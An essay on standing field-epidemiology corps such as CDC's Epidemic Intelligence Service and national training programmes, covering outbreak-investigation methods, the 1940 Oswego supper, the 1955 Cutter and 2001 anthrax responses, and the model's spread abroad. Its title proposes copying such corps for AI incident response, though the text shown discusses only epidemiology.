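# Standing field-epidemiology corps, their routine outbreak work, and the case for copying them in AI incident response

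## How an outbreak investigation works and who carries it out

Field epidemiology is the investigation of disease where it occurs, to find a cause quickly enough to act on it. Most investigations concern small, familiar events, such as food poisoning after a banquet or pneumonia in a nursing home. Some governments keep a standing corps of investigators who do this routine work and also respond to major emergencies. The oldest is the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency of the United States. Other countries have copied it. A standing corps is also one option for staffing the technical investigation of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised.

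*Defining Field Epidemiology* (Goodman, Buehler and Mott), the opening chapter of CDC's field manual, lists the conditions that separate this work from planned research. The problem is unexpected and needs a quick response, the epidemiologists have to travel to it, and the urgency limits how much they can study before somebody must act. Investigators therefore face a hard judgement about when to stop collecting data. In 1975, during a large outbreak of *E. coli* disease at Crater Lake National Park in Oregon, officials delayed control measures by one day to get firmer evidence. The delay led to a Congressional hearing and charges of a cover-up.

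### The steps of an investigation

An outbreak is more cases of a disease than expected in a given place and time. The expected number usually comes from surveillance, the continuous collection and reading of disease reports. *Investigating an Outbreak*, a lesson from CDC's self-study course, divides the work into thirteen steps, and *Conducting a Field Investigation* (King, Bensyl and colleagues, 2025) divides it into ten. In practice, investigators do several steps at once and change the order to suit the outbreak.

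Investigators have to confirm the outbreak, because reports can rise without a rise in disease. A new doctor may report cases more diligently than the last one, a laboratory may make an error, or a resort town's population may double for the summer. Investigators compare the count with earlier weeks or years, check the laboratory results and, where they can, talk to some of the patients.

Investigators then write a case definition, a standard set of criteria for deciding whether a person has the illness in question. In an outbreak, it normally adds limits of time, place and person to the symptoms. It can be very short. Leung, Phan and colleagues, who investigated a catered lunch in Connecticut in 2016, counted anyone at the lunch who developed abdominal pain or diarrhoea within 24 hours. The common mistake is to write the suspected cause into the definition. If investigators suspect the west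 wing of a factory and count only sick people from that wing, they can't find out whether illness was more common there than in the rest of the factory. They often begin with a loose definition so that they miss few cases, and tighten it before they test hypotheses about the cause.

Once investigators have a case definition, they search for more cases, since the ones that raised the alarm are often a small and unrepresentative share. They call hospitals and laboratories, ask patients whether they know anyone else who is ill, and enter each person as a row in a table called a line listing. They use this table to describe the outbreak by time, place and person. To show timing, they draw an epidemic curve, a bar chart of cases by the date or hour when illness began. A steep rise and a slower fall suggest that everyone was exposed to the same source at about the same time. A disease that spreads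 from person to person should in theory produce a series of growing waves, though few real outbreaks show this pattern clearly.

The description suggests a hypothesis, and testing it comes down to what CDC's *Introduction to Epidemiology* sums up as counting, dividing and comparing. Two quantities do most of the work:

- attack rate = number of people in a group who fell ill ÷ number of people in the group
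- relative risk = attack rate among people with the exposure ÷ attack rate among people without it

A relative risk of 1 means that the exposure made no difference to the rate of illness. *Measures of Association*, another part of CDC's course, includes a worked example from a 2002 chickenpox outbreak among Oregon schoolchildren. Of the 152 vaccinated children, 18 fell ill, an attack rate of 12%, compared with 3 of the 7 unvaccinated children, or 43%. The relative risk was therefore 0.28. Case counts alone would have made the vaccine look useless or harmful, because most of the children who fell ill were vaccinated.

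To calculate attack rates, investigators need a list of everybody who might have fallen ill, and often no such list exists. They then use a case-control study, which compares patients with a sample of healthy people, the controls. During an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, in Louisiana in 1990, the patients did not cluster by home or workplace and had no special connection with the town's cooling towers. The investigators questioned 27 patients and 54 controls and found that 25 of the patients had shopped at one grocery store, compared with 28 of the controls. The odds ratio, which is used in place of the relative risk in such studies, was 11.6. The investigators then asked people where in the store they had gone, and the answers suggested that the source was a machine that sprayed mist over the vegetables. The laboratory found the outbreak strain in the machine's water.

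Control measures should start early, even though they come late in the list of steps. A single child with measles may justify a vaccination campaign before anyone knows where the child caught it. Afterwards, the team watches surveillance reports to see whether new cases stop, briefs the local authorities, and writes a report with recommendations.

### A worked example: the Oswego church supper of 1940

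On 18 April 1940 a church in Lycoming, Oswego County, New York, held a supper. The next day the village health officer reported an outbreak of stomach illness, and the state sent A. M. Rubin, an epidemiologist in training, to investigate. CDC still teaches from his data. Its case study, *Oswego* (Ames, Wheeler and colleagues, 2003), reports that Rubin interviewed 75 of the 80 people known to have attended. Of these, 46 had fallen ill with nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea and abdominal pain. Relatives who had stayed at home were well.

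The line listing in the case study gives the hour each illness began. Forty-four of the 46 illnesses began between 9 p.m. and 2:30 a.m., which fits one shared source. For the 22 patients whose mealtime Rubin knew, the gap between eating and illness ran from three to seven hours, with a median of four. A gap this short suggests a toxin already present in the food.

The investigators still had to work out which food was responsible. The church had served fourteen items of food and drink, and most people had eaten several. The table gives figures for four of these items, calculated from the line listing.

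| Food | Ill among those who ate it | Ill among those who did not | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla ice cream | 43 of 54 (80%) | 3 of 21 (14%) | 5.6 |
| Cakes | 27 of 40 (68%) | 19 of 35 (54%) | 1.2 |
| Baked ham | 29 of 46 (63%) | 17 of 29 (59%) | 1.1 |
| Chocolate ice cream | 25 of 47 (53%) | 20 of 27 (74%) | 0.7 |

(One guest's answer about the chocolate ice cream is missing.)

Vanilla ice cream stands out because the attack rate is high among those who ate it and low among those who did not, and because it could account for 43 of the 46 cases. Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far a table departs from what chance would produce, is about 27, well above the usual threshold of 3.84.

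The last row shows that a single row of such a table can mislead. Chocolate ice cream did not protect people as the vaccine did in Oregon, although the row alone would suggest that it did. Chocolate eaters fell ill less often because they included nearly everyone who had avoided the dangerous vanilla, since 19 of the 21 guests who skipped the vanilla had chocolate.

A relative risk of 5.6 is an association and does not by itself prove that the ice cream made anyone ill, but other evidence makes that much more likely. The state laboratory found large numbers of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can produce a toxin in food, in the vanilla ice cream and only a few staphylococci in the chocolate. One child had eaten a dish of the vanilla at eleven in the morning while watching it freeze, and was ill by three in the afternoon, three hours before the supper began. All three patients who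 had not eaten vanilla had eaten chocolate, and Rubin thought that the shared serving scoop had probably carried bacteria from the vanilla to the chocolate. However, nobody took stool samples, and the laboratory methods of 1940 could not match the strain in the ice cream to a particular person.

The figures also can't show how the bacteria got into the vanilla. Rubin called the source unclear. In 1972, Michael Gross, an EIS officer working in the New York State health department, visited Lycoming and spoke to the village health officer. *Oswego County Revisited*, Gross's account, reports that the health officer remembered one of the women who had made the ice cream showing him a small, draining infection on her finger the morning after the supper. If the sore had discharged into the mix, a night at room temperature would have let the bacteria multiply enough to cause the outbreak. But this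 is one man's memory after 32 years. The two main makers of the ice cream did not recall any such sore, and the woman's hospital records from that month do not confirm it. It seems fairly clear that the state's investigators never interviewed the health officer, perhaps because each thought the other had. Both of the former trainees whom Gross traced remembered doing the whole job alone.

### Who does the investigating

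In the United States, city and county health departments are the first to be responsible for investigating an outbreak. According to Vugia, Goodman and colleagues in *Initiating Operations*, they use their own staff and turn to the state if the problem outgrows them, and the state can turn to CDC. An official with the authority to request help must do so, and investigators have abandoned field investigations for lack of such a request. CDC calls its short investigations Epi-Aids and also does them for federal agencies and other countries. The visiting team works under the local officials, who handle the press. In a large emergency, the same system has to provide surge, the rapid addition of trained people beyond normal staffing.

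Many of the people CDC sends are EIS officers. The EIS, founded in 1951 because of fears of biological warfare, is a two-year programme in which health professionals learn field epidemiology by doing it, some at CDC and some, like Gross, in a state health department. Every class since the first has worked through the Oswego data in its opening course, but most of the training is casework, and officers cannot always tell at first whether a case is ordinary. On 2 August 1976 an EIS officer named Robert Craven took a telephone call from a nurse in Philadelphia about two patients with severe respiratory illness, one of whom had died. Both had attended a convention of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation. Further calls that day revealed 18 deaths among people who had been there, and by evening investigators knew of another 71 cases of what was later named Legionnaires' disease.

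Outside the United States, the usual form is the Field Epidemiology Training Program (FETP), a national or regional programme that trains investigators mainly through supervised work, often in several tiers of length and difficulty. Goodman and colleagues counted more than 70 programmes modelled on the EIS when they wrote. Countries own these programmes, usually through their health ministries, so trainees investigate their own country's diseases within its health system. In most of these countries, the local FETP is the nearest thing to a standing corps, rather than a visiting American team.

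### The claim about readiness

Much of the case for such a corps rests on the plausible claim that people who investigate ordinary outbreaks are readier for a major one than people whom a government holds in reserve or trains by drills alone. But a busy corps may not be skilled, and even a skilled one may not change how an emergency turns out. Rubin identified the right dish at Lycoming, but he probably didn't shorten anyone's illness, since every patient recovered within 30 hours. His report says officials condemned the leftover ice cream on 19 May, which may be a slip for 19 April; if the date is correct, they took a month. The claim also has three parts, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

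One argument for routine casework is that it builds skill. Goodman and colleagues compare outbreak investigations to medical residencies, in which young doctors learn while they treat patients. The comparison is plausible, but it is an analogy from CDC's own manual, not a measurement. It also doesn't show how much casework teaches beyond a good drill. Students can learn to calculate an attack rate from a classroom drill like the Oswego exercise, but the exercise gives them a finished line listing. They may need real casework to learn to notice that an interview was missed while there is still time to do it.

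Another part of the argument is that practice maintains skill once a person has it. EIS officers serve for two years and most are still learning, so the skills that might fade are those of their supervisors and of former officers whom CDC could call back in an emergency. Evidence that officers improve during their two years would not show how skilled they are ten years later, or whether occasional casework in between would have helped.

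The argument depends most on its remaining part, that skill gained on small outbreaks carries over to a much larger event. Some of it surely does, because investigators define, count and compare cases in a pandemic much as they do after a church supper. But they also face new demands in a larger event. At Lycoming the investigators had a closed list of 80 guests, one evening to reconstruct and an illness that passed in a day. During the 2003 epidemic of the respiratory disease SARS, by CDC's account, the agency published its first case definition in March and had changed it several times by June, while it was still learning what the disease was. In the 2001 anthrax attacks, according to Vugia and colleagues, epidemiologists had to work inside a command structure shared with other agencies. In a suspected attack like that, the police may be in charge of the site, and every sample may have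 to stand up in court.

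## An American corps founded against biological warfare and employed on ordinary outbreaks, 1949 to 2014

CDC grew out of a wartime agency that controlled malaria around military bases in the American South. It was originally called the Communicable Disease Center, and Congress had charged it with helping the states control infectious disease. It needed epidemiologists for this work, but few were available. In 1949 it hired Alexander Langmuir from Johns Hopkins University as its first chief epidemiologist, a post he held until 1970. In *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control* (1980), Langmuir recalled that a year of intensive recruiting had brought him two young physicians who were keen but untrained in epidemiology.

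### Langmuir's argument

Langmuir used the threat of biological warfare to argue for training more epidemiologists. He reasoned that the country already had too few for its ordinary civilian needs, and that even a slight chance of a germ attack would increase the need. He thought it prudent to recruit and train a large number and tie them closely to state and local health authorities. His argument did not depend on an attack being likely, and the epidemiologists would be useful even if none came.

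Langmuir argued in a 1951 paper that a biological attack was possible, and CDC (1951) printed a summary in its *Bulletin* that May. He drew on a federal defence manual of December 1950, which dismissed talk of new germs of "super virulence" and concentrated on two methods of attack. An enemy might release clouds of germs over cities, or a saboteur might contaminate food, water or the air inside an important building. Everyone understood how food and water could spread disease, but for airborne attack Langmuir relied on evidence from laboratory accidents. At Michigan State College, 45 students and staff in one building had caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, about a month after somebody used a centrifuge in the basement. Particles smaller than five thousandths of a millimetre can reach the deepest parts of the lungs, and in animal experiments, germs carried in such particles caused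 infection at doses hundreds or thousands of times smaller than germs carried in large ones. If an accident could contaminate the air of one building, he argued, an enemy could do the same to any building on purpose, and to a city with the right bombs or generators.

The accidents are good evidence that inhaled germs can infect people throughout a building. They are much weaker evidence about a cloud of germs drifting over a city, and no evidence that any government meant to release one.

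Hamilton, who directed the EIS when he wrote *The Epidemic Intelligence Service* (2006), reports that earlier attempts to fund a training programme had failed, and that Congress paid for it once Langmuir presented it as a defence against a secret attack. The name came from Joseph Mountin, a senior Public Health Service official, who blurted out in a meeting that they needed an epidemic intelligence service. Langmuir and Andrews used that name in *Biological Warfare Defense* (1952), which described the new corps to the American Public Health Association. Drexler's *Bioterror* (2002) quotes Langmuir's requirement that epidemiologists be "available for call at a moment's notice anywhere in the country". But Hamilton also quotes him as saying that the ultimate aim was a wider understanding of epidemiology "in war and peace". Langmuir seems to have believed in the threat and also seen that it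 could help him get money for something he wanted anyway.

### Winning the work and finding the people

CDC's rival for the work was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. NIH had half a century of successful epidemic investigations behind it, including studies of plague, typhus and pellagra, while CDC's only claim was its charter, which obliged it to help the states. When CDC officials asked whether NIH would take responsibility for answering every request, Langmuir remembered the answer as "Certainly not. Only the interesting ones." The agencies agreed that each would clear the requests it received with the other before sending a team. CDC was soon answering nearly all of them. On the day a request arrived, CDC sent a confidential memorandum to the officials who needed to know, a group that eventually grew to more than 200.

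The corps took on ordinary outbreaks because CDC had promised to answer every call. Nobody had shown that such outbreaks were the best preparation for a germ attack, although Langmuir soon came to see every call, even a false alarm, as good training.

The corps got its first recruits because of the Korean War, which began in June 1950. A draft of doctors was to take effect in July 1951, and within one week in September 1950, several doctors wrote to CDC hoping to meet their draft obligation by doing epidemiology. Langmuir sent a recruiting letter to medical schools and schools of public health, and in July 1951 the first class of 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer reported for duty in Atlanta.

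The draft kept sending him applicants through the 1960s, and his problem became how to choose among them. He made a point of warning good candidates that they would be on call for travel, would have little chance to practise clinical medicine for two years, and could not negotiate their posting in advance. Many chose the armed forces instead. He described those who remained as adventurous people who liked to travel. The early officers' record therefore reflects who they were as well as what the EIS taught them. The corps did outlast the draft. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that CDC was choosing about 80 officers a year from more than 500 applicants.

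### The rules of service

Each class began with an intensive course in Atlanta. Professors from Johns Hopkins taught the first course because CDC lacked the staff. The course covered methods of investigation but not the workings of CDC and the Public Health Service, which Langmuir thought recruits would learn better on the job. As the course grew to more than 100 students, pairs of EIS officers, most with only a year's experience, took over much of the teaching in small groups. Langmuir believed that people learn more from a colleague slightly ahead of them than from a senior one. Teaching also trained the officers, who started work three weeks before the recruits arrived, reworked every exercise and added at least one new one.

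About half the officers then took up posts at CDC's headquarters or field stations. Most of the others went to state health departments, and a few to universities. The state postings gave CDC the close ties with local authorities that Langmuir had argued for. They also put officers where the first reports of an outbreak arrive.

Officers had to be on call at all times, wherever they worked. The Surgeon General, who heads the Public Health Service, could order any of them to an emergency, and CDC expected to call each of them more than once a year. A request from a state took priority over any research, however important. Some state health officers and university consultants resented losing their officers at short notice, but Langmuir says CDC rarely relaxed the rule. CDC kept the promise that had won it the work by responding quickly. State officials who telephoned for help were astonished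 to find a young epidemiologist in the office the next morning, and sometimes the same day. The rule also gave every officer some field experience, including those with desk jobs in Atlanta.

The money came entirely from programmes against particular diseases, and its source determined where officers could work. When CDC received large sums to promote immunisation, for example, more officers went to state and local health departments. The lack of a separate training budget was a weakness, but a programme that paid an officer's salary could expect useful work in return. Langmuir later urged other large health organisations to fund training from their own budgets in the same way, arguing that trainees earn their keep "many times over".

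Orders followed the normal chain of command, but officers could discuss scientific questions directly with headquarters. *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive* (Kelsey, 2006) compares the EIS's chief officer to a hospital's chief resident, the post on which Langmuir had modelled the role. The chief ran the training, helped match recruits to posts and supervise officers in the field, and went out to investigate outbreaks like everyone else.

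Every spring from 1952, the whole corps met for a week. Officers had ten minutes each to present an investigation and then faced ten minutes of discussion, which Langmuir called "often relentlessly critical". Incoming recruits attended to see what they were joining. CDC also invited former officers and could nearly always pay their expenses. It justified the cost with the original idea of an alumni reserve, that people who kept in touch with the corps and each other would be better prepared if a national emergency ever required large numbers of epidemiologists.

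### The ordinary caseload

Two studies, both written mainly by people from CDC, show what the corps did between emergencies. In *Epidemic Assistance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2011), Thacker, Stroup and Sencer used the agency's bound reports to count 4,484 Epi-Aids from 1946 to 2005, involving 2,815 officers. Coronado and colleagues counted 807 from 2005 to 2014, so the studies overlap by a year.

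| Period | Epi-Aids | Reports containing no statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1955 | 136 | not given |
| 1956–1965 | 500 | 65% |
| 1966–1975 | 1,077 | 47% |
| 1976–1985 | 1,018 | 22.5% |
| 1986–1995 | 907 | not given |
| 1996–2005 | 846 | 3% |
| 2005–2014 | 807 | not given |

The last column is about the closest thing to a measure of skill in these studies. It shows a large improvement in analysis, but Thacker and colleagues attributed part of that to computers and the teaching in the introductory course. They did not rigorously grade the quality of the investigations.

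In the first decade, all but three Epi-Aids concerned infections. Langmuir accepted any problem that somebody could remotely describe as an epidemic, and the range widened. Officers investigated homicides in Atlanta in 1973, deaths from heat in Chicago and Milwaukee in 1995, and shops that sold tobacco to children. In West Virginia they assessed whether people had pavements to walk on. About 22% of Epi-Aids in 2005–2014 concerned something other than infection, compared with 8% before 1960. In the 1960s and 1970s the corps investigated more than 100 clusters of cancer cases for an infectious cause and never found one, but CDC's chronic disease programme grew out of the attempt.

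Many calls were false alarms. Between 1966 and 1975, officers investigated 55 suspected outbreaks of botulism, poisoning by a bacterial toxin, and confirmed 29. Between 1966 and 1972, they investigated 11 suspected outbreaks of smallpox or cowpox inside the United States. None was smallpox, and the cause was usually chickenpox or insect bites. These calls may be the routine work that most resembled preparation for a catastrophe, because officers had to treat each one as possibly real until they could rule it out.

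Six states, including New York, and the District of Columbia requested no Epi-Aids in the first decade. New York's health officer, Herman Hilleboe, reportedly said, "I don't want any of Langmuir's storm troopers in New York." Every state asked for help at least once in each later decade. Requests from abroad grew from 11% of the total in 1946–2005 to 20% in 2005–2014. In the later period, officers supported 68 countries, and more than half of the international requests came from Africa.

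Outsiders can check only part of this work. The reports are internal, partly because they may identify patients. Of the 807 recent Epi-Aids, 394 led to at least one publication. The median delay was 196 days for CDC's own weekly bulletin and 828 days for a journal article. *Examples of applied public health* (Carroll, Rashid and colleagues, 2017) lists investigations of synthetic marijuana, arsenic in private wells and chemical spills among those that were never published. It also notes that publication is not a direct measure of any effect on public health.

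### How busy each officer was

The totals are large, but so is the number of officers who shared the work. Coronado and colleagues counted 1,522 deployments, with one officer sent on one Epi-Aid counting as one deployment. A rough estimate for 2005–2014 is:

- deployments per year = 1,522 ÷ 10 = about 152
- officers serving at one time = 80 in each class × 2 classes = about 160
- deployments per officer per year = 152 ÷ 160 = about 0.95

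The average officer thus went on about one Epi-Aid a year, or two during the whole programme, slightly fewer than Langmuir had expected. Because the average team included two officers, there were only about 0.5 separate investigations per officer each year (81 ÷ 160).

The corps used to be busier by this measure. According to figures in Langmuir, it took in about 44 people a year in the 1960s and 1970s, so about 87 were serving at any time. It carried out 108 Epi-Aids a year between 1966 and 1975, or about 1.2 per officer. Thacker and colleagues link the later levelling-off to stronger state and local health departments and more complex investigations.

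Epi-Aids are only part of the fieldwork. An Epi-Aid team normally includes an officer from outside the area, whereas an officer posted to a state health department investigates outbreaks in that state as part of the regular job. One such officer led a Milwaukee investigation, which was not an Epi-Aid, that traced an outbreak affecting more than 400,000 people to a parasite in the public water supply. Coronado and colleagues put the work outside the formal system at 600 to 800 field investigations a year, and Drexler gives 800 to 1,000 for the EIS as a whole. If EIS officers had done all of the 600 to 800, each would have done about four or five a year in addition to Epi-Aids, but the true figure must be lower because other CDC staff did some of them.

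This work also explains why CDC's best-known total is so much higher than the number of Epi-Aids. *Epidemiology and Public Health at CDC* (Thacker, 2006) credits about 2,700 officers with an estimated 10,000 investigations since 1951. Fewer than 4,500 of these were Epi-Aids, and the other 5,500 or so were presumably investigations outside the formal system. But 5,500 investigations over 55 years average only 100 a year, and at a rate of 600 a year the corps would have completed them in less than ten years. Either the early decades were much quieter or CDC has used the word "investigation" for different things. The Epi-Aid count is more reliable because it rests on filed reports, though it leaves out much of what officers did.

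### The Cutter incident, 1955

The corps' first major test came from Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that the vaccine had succeeded in its trial, and mass vaccination began five days later. Manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. Langmuir had already planned a polio surveillance system, largely because he expected some vaccine failures.

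On 25 April CDC learned of a baby in Chicago who had developed polio nine days after vaccination. An EIS epidemiologist arrived the next morning. An officer in Napa, California, then telephoned to report a second case, and by the end of that day the count was six. Some people were calling for an end to all vaccination. Langmuir went to Washington and got permission for an emergency programme of national surveillance. It occupied every EIS officer, 11 in their second year and 32 in their first.

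According to Hamilton, by 6 May they had identified the Cutter company's vaccine as the likely source. On 8 May the Surgeon General suspended the vaccination programme. The officers worked with the states to trace the disease to two lots of Cutter vaccine, some of which contained live virus, and they cleared the other four manufacturers. By 1 June, according to Thacker, CDC had persuaded the authorities to resume vaccination. The investigators had compared manufacturers much as Rubin compared dishes after the Oswego supper, but they had to find their cases across a whole country.

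This is good evidence that a standing corps is valuable. CDC had people who could travel at once, and some were already in the states where cases appeared. Clearing four manufacturers was also an achievement, since the proposed alternative was to abandon the vaccine.

The incident is weaker evidence that routine casework had made the officers ready. Three-quarters of them had served for less than a year. The corps had also worked on polio before, evaluating another treatment against it in 1953 and helping with the trial of Salk's vaccine, so the officers could apply lessons from similar work. Langmuir's surveillance plan may have mattered at least as much as their experience. Although CDC never classed the incident as an Epi-Aid, it had a lasting effect on the agency's routine work. CDC continued the polio surveillance and copied it for influenza during the 1957 pandemic.

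### The anthrax letters, 2001

The corps was fifty years old when it faced the kind of emergency it had been created for. On 11 September 2001, CDC sent two EIS officers to help New York City's health department. Officials feared that someone might also release a biological weapon. Three days later, 34 more officers arrived to set up syndromic surveillance at 15 hospitals. This system counts patients by their symptoms so that staff can notice an unusual disease before anyone has diagnosed it.

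On 4 October the Florida health department received a report of a possible case of inhalation anthrax, a severe infection caught by breathing in bacterial spores. The EIS officer posted to Florida investigated immediately, and a CDC team flew in the same day. Four officers went to North Carolina, which the patient had recently visited. When a patient connected with the NBC television studios in New York developed anthrax of the skin, ten of the officers working on hospital surveillance moved to that investigation. They spent four days collecting data and samples and counselling NBC's employees, and 27 more officers joined the work in New York over the next four weeks.

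Fifty EIS staff went to Washington between mid-October and mid-January to investigate anthrax exposure from a letter sent to Senator Tom Daschle. Others went to New Jersey and Connecticut after investigators discovered that the postal system was spreading the spores. Hamilton counts 113 officers in the field, and most of the rest staffed CDC's emergency operations centre or state response centres. He gives the size of the corps only for spring 2003, when it had 161 officers. If it was about as large in 2001, about 70% of its officers were in the field and almost all were working on the response to the anthrax letters.

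None of these officers can have had much practice with inhalation anthrax. The Florida patient was the first American to die of it in 25 years, according to Drexler, and doctors had reported only 18 cases in the United States between 1900 and 1976. Only 4% to 5% of Epi-Aids involved agents that CDC classes as the most serious terrorist threats, both in the first years of the EIS and in 2001–2005. Officers' ordinary work had given them a general method of investigation and the habit of leaving at short notice. As the weeks passed in 2001, they spent more time on work other than investigation, helping to give antibiotics to workers who might have been exposed, which involved managing supplies and explaining risks.

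Hamilton writes that he and his colleagues believe the skills officers learn in ordinary emergencies equip them for a biological attack. The belief is reasonable and he was well placed to judge, but he also headed the programme. His figures show that the corps was available and moved quickly, though they cannot establish whether EIS officers reduced deaths or whether officers with more casework experience performed better.

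They do show the limits of a corps of this size. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, 102 of the 161 officers worked on CDC's response, and 17 of them went abroad. Carroll and colleagues report that CDC sent 98 officers to evacuation centres and damaged areas after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Each emergency occupied more than half of the corps, so CDC would have needed staff from outside it to handle two at once.

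### The former officers as a reserve

Langmuir thought that he knew where to look. By 1980 he could account for 979 people who had completed their two years. (The heading of his table says that they joined between 1971 and 1977, which must be a mistake, since the EIS recruited only 412 people in the whole of the 1970s.)

| Where they worked | Former officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private practice or business | 296 | 30% |
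| Universities, full time | 278 | 28% |
| Federal government, including 144 at CDC | 206 | 21% |
| Other health agencies or groups | 74 | 8% |
| State or local health departments | 61 | 6% |
| Residency or further study | 59 | 6% |
| Other | 5 | under 1% |

Langmuir wrote that in a national disaster, the 267 in federal, state and local posts would form a disciplined body of experts who knew each other and would take up their places instantly. The other 712 would be a substantial reserve, and he expected the "vast majority" of them to answer a call to duty.

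He offered no survey, trial call-up or signed commitment to support this. The 267 already had public jobs, where many would have been needed in a disaster. They improved the regular workforce but added few people to it. The 712 were the true reserve, and the largest group among them worked in private practice or business. Some had probably not investigated an outbreak for many years. Langmuir says a substantial number of them came back for the spring conference, but not how many. A week of short talks could keep people informed and acquainted, but it involved no casework, so attendance is a poor test of whether old skills had lasted.

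The emergencies of the next quarter-century did little to settle the question. Hamilton describes serving officers as CDC's main source of surge staff during SARS, and his account of the anthrax response mentions no general call-up of former officers. The reserve Langmuir described therefore remained largely a plan, though former officers might have come if called.

His evidence better supports a more modest claim, that former officers formed a useful network. State epidemiologists who had served in the EIS knew whom to call at CDC, and doctors in private practice had often reported the first cases of a new epidemic. Later classes may have stayed closer to the work. Carroll and colleagues say that nearly 90% of officers continue in public health careers. This should keep their skills fresher than private practice would, but it also means that most would already have a job to do in an emergency.

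### Preparedness sold on fear

Five months before the anthrax letters, the historians Fee and Brown published *Preemptive biopreparedness* (2001), a critical account of Langmuir's campaign. They concluded that the United States had no real cause to fear a Communist biological attack, and that the preparations contributed to the Cold War climate, narrowed the scope of public health work and brought no sustained benefit to health programmes across the country.

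Langmuir's closest thing to a reply predates the criticism. In *Early publications on BW theory*, a memorandum he wrote to two colleagues at about the time of the 1991 Gulf War, he explained why he had written his papers on biological warfare (BW) forty years earlier. He had wanted to "demystify" a subject that secrecy and professional distaste had kept out of open discussion, and to plead for a small measure of intelligent preparedness. He had reread the papers and found nothing to retract. He added that a single proven attack, even a small one by terrorists, would quickly end the general complacency, and ten years later one did.

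The anthrax letters of 2001 do not refute Fee and Brown, though, because their claim concerned Communist governments in the 1950s. Langmuir's own memorandum gives them some support. He recalled sensing, while he advised the Army's Chemical Corps, that the most senior strategists had no use for biological weapons because nobody had demonstrated their military value. He also admitted that his public campaign had no permanent impact that he knew of and that the civil defence programme had withered away. He was not a detached observer of the threat, as he had sat since 1947 on a secret committee that recommended a major expansion of research on biological warfare, for attack as well as defence.

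The charge of narrowing is harder to apply to the EIS itself. The corps concentrated on infections in its early years, but that was CDC's charter, and it later took on cancer, injuries and birth defects. Fear distorted public health only if the money would otherwise have gone to something broader. Hamilton's account suggests that it might not have, at least for training, because Langmuir had tried and failed to fund the programme without the military argument.

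The historians have a stronger case on lasting benefits to health programmes across the country. Only 61 of the 979 former officers were working in state or local health departments when Langmuir counted them, and he acknowledged that the national need for epidemiologists was still far from met. Against that, officers carried out thousands of investigations at the request of those departments. The military argument had helped to secure funding for the corps, but the states decided most of what it did, because CDC had promised to come whenever they called.

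## The spread of the model to other countries, 1975 to 2026

Canada started the first programme modelled on the EIS outside the United States in 1975, and Thailand followed in 1980 with CDC's support. *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* (Jones, Dicker and colleagues, 2017) reports that CDC had helped to launch about 45 programmes by the end of 2016. Besides money, CDC's main contribution was a resident advisor, an experienced epidemiologist who lived in the country for the first few years and guided the training. Most of these advisors had been through the EIS or another FETP. Some former EIS officers therefore kept doing fieldwork as teachers abroad, whereas Langmuir had imagined them as a reserve at home.

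Other organisations spread the model too. In 1993 Zimbabwe became the first country to join Public Health Schools Without Walls, and Uganda and Ghana soon followed. *Strengthening field-based training in low and middle-income countries* (2009) reports that Rockefeller money funded the scheme. Trainees in these programmes spent about 40% of their time in the classroom, more than in a typical FETP, and earned a master's degree. The European Programme for Intervention Epidemiology Training (EPIET) began in 1995. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the European Union's public health agency, has coordinated it since 2007 and shares the cost with the member states. Germany has run its own two-year programme since 1996.

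In 1997 the directors of several programmes formed a global network, the Training Programs in Epidemiology and Public Health Interventions Network (TEPHINET), to help spread the model and maintain its quality. The African Field Epidemiology Network (AFENET) followed in 2005, and other regions later formed their own networks. TEPHINET began accrediting programmes in 2016, starting with the EIS and the Canadian and British programmes. *Evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs* (Flint, Housen and colleagues, 2025) counts 18 accredited programmes out of 98, though the other 80 may also be good.

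### Serving health workers instead of new recruits

An FETP usually trains people who already work for the government, whereas the EIS takes on new recruits. *Training the Global Public Health Workforce Through Applied Epidemiology Training Programs* (Schneider, Evering-Watley and colleagues, 2011) describes the typical trainee as a full-time employee of the health ministry. The ministry releases the trainee for classes, and the trainee then does the practical part of the course in the same post, supervised by a mentor. Most graduates keep working in their own country's health system.

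A field epidemiology training program (FETP) does more to improve a country's existing workforce than to enlarge it. In an emergency, trainees who leave for the field may leave their ordinary work undone. The advantage is that the investigators already know the country and are still there when a disease comes back.

An investigation in India shows the value of having investigators based in the country. In one area, 133 children went to hospital with an unexplained brain illness in May and June 2013, and 59 died. Similar outbreaks had occurred since 1995, and several attempts to find the cause had failed. Investigators from India's FETP, also called the Epidemic Intelligence Service, noticed that many of the children had low blood sugar. Ackee fruit poisoning also causes low blood sugar, and local growers produced litchi, a related fruit. When the outbreak returned in 2014, the team found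 a strong association between the illness and eating litchi, and laboratory tests found the same kind of toxins in the fruit and in the children. A visiting team could have done this work, but would have had to come back a year later.

### The three tiers

The number of available mentors limits how many people a two-year programme can train. Each trainee needs close supervision from an experienced field epidemiologist, and a new programme may have only its resident advisor. Schneider and colleagues report that a class usually has 8 to 12 trainees a year. Many health workers also don't need two years of training. A district officer has to notice an unusual rise in cases and report it, but may never need to design a case-control study.

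The Central American programme dealt with both problems by dividing the training into three tiers, a structure many other countries have copied. All three tiers teach surveillance, field investigation, data analysis and communication, but at different depths. Trainees spend roughly 75% to 80% of their time on practical work, mostly in their own workplaces. The table uses 75%.

| Tier | Usual length | Practical work, at 75% | Intended post |
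|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline, or Basic | 3 months | about 10 weeks | Surveillance officer in a district or below |
| Intermediate | 9 months (range 6–12) | about 7 months | Health officer at district or regional level |
| Advanced | 2 years | about 18 months | Epidemiologist at regional or national level |

There is some early evidence that the shorter courses help. After Hurricane Stan struck Guatemala in 2005, areas with graduates of the tiered programme reported better surveillance data than other areas. However, those areas may have had better health offices to begin with.

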